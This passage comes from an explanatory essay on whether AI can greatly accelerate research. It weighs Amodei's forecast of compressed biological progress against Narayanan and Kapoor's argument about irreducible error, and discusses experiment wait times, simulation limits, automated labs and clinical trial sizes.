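Amodei expects AI to improve experiments in this way. He predicts that a system that does nearly everything biologists do, including designing experiments and inventing instruments, could achieve 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, which is about ten times faster. In the example, that speed-up would require cutting the time spent on experiments from 90 days to 10, so almost all of the gain would have to come from better experiments rather than faster thought.

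### Tasks with little room for improvement

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are more sceptical in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think computers far surpass people at chess because human limitations matter unusually much there. In many other tasks, much of the error is irreducible, so even a perfect reasoner would make it. Their example is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, where they predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams using simple software.

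Suppose all the available evidence gives one candidate a 55 per cent chance of winning. A perfect reasoner would pick that candidate and still be wrong 45 per cent of the time. A person who analysed the evidence less well but picked the same candidate would be right just as often. Laboratory biologists are limited by having to wait for experiments, whereas these forecasters are limited because the information that would settle the question does not exist yet or nobody has collected it.

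One reply is that whether an error is irreducible depends on the data available. People can't predict a coin toss by looking at the coin beforehand, but they might predict it well if a fast camera measured the coin's speed and spin in the air. Similarly, a forecaster who interviewed far more voters might improve on the 55 per cent. This reply applies where a system can collect new data, which takes time, money and often permission. More data would not help predict events that depend on accidents nobody could measure in advance.

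Simulation can replace some experiments. AlphaFold often predicts a protein's structure in minutes or hours, whereas measuring one can take a laboratory months or years. But AlphaFold learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories measured over about five decades. Biologists have no comparable data for many other questions, such as how a new drug will affect a patient's liver over ten years. Before a simulation could replace experiments on those questions, somebody would have to collect the data and then test the simulation on cases unlike those it learned from.

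Automated laboratories save time by running many experiments at once and through the night. Enough robots could finish 90 independent one-day tests in a day, but if each test depends on the result of the one before, the project still takes 90 days. A better theory might let researchers skip some tests, but only if existing data are good enough to support the theory.

Clinical trials are perhaps the hardest case. Amodei thinks they take so long partly because most drugs work only slightly. The number of patients needed to detect an effect is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a drug with twice the effect needs about a quarter as many patients. He also notes that regulators authorised the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months. This is a good argument that a cleverer drug designer could shorten trials as well as the search for drugs. It applies less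 to rare side effects, which doctors can find only by treating many people, or to harm that takes years to appear.

Many ordinary intellectual tasks involve both kinds of feedback. The accountant can check at once whether the figures in the Portuguese return add up, but she may have to wait months to learn whether the tax office accepts her reading of a new rule, and thinking faster won't shorten the wait. She might avoid it by asking for a ruling in advance, or by studying how the office decided similar cases, if it has published those decisions.
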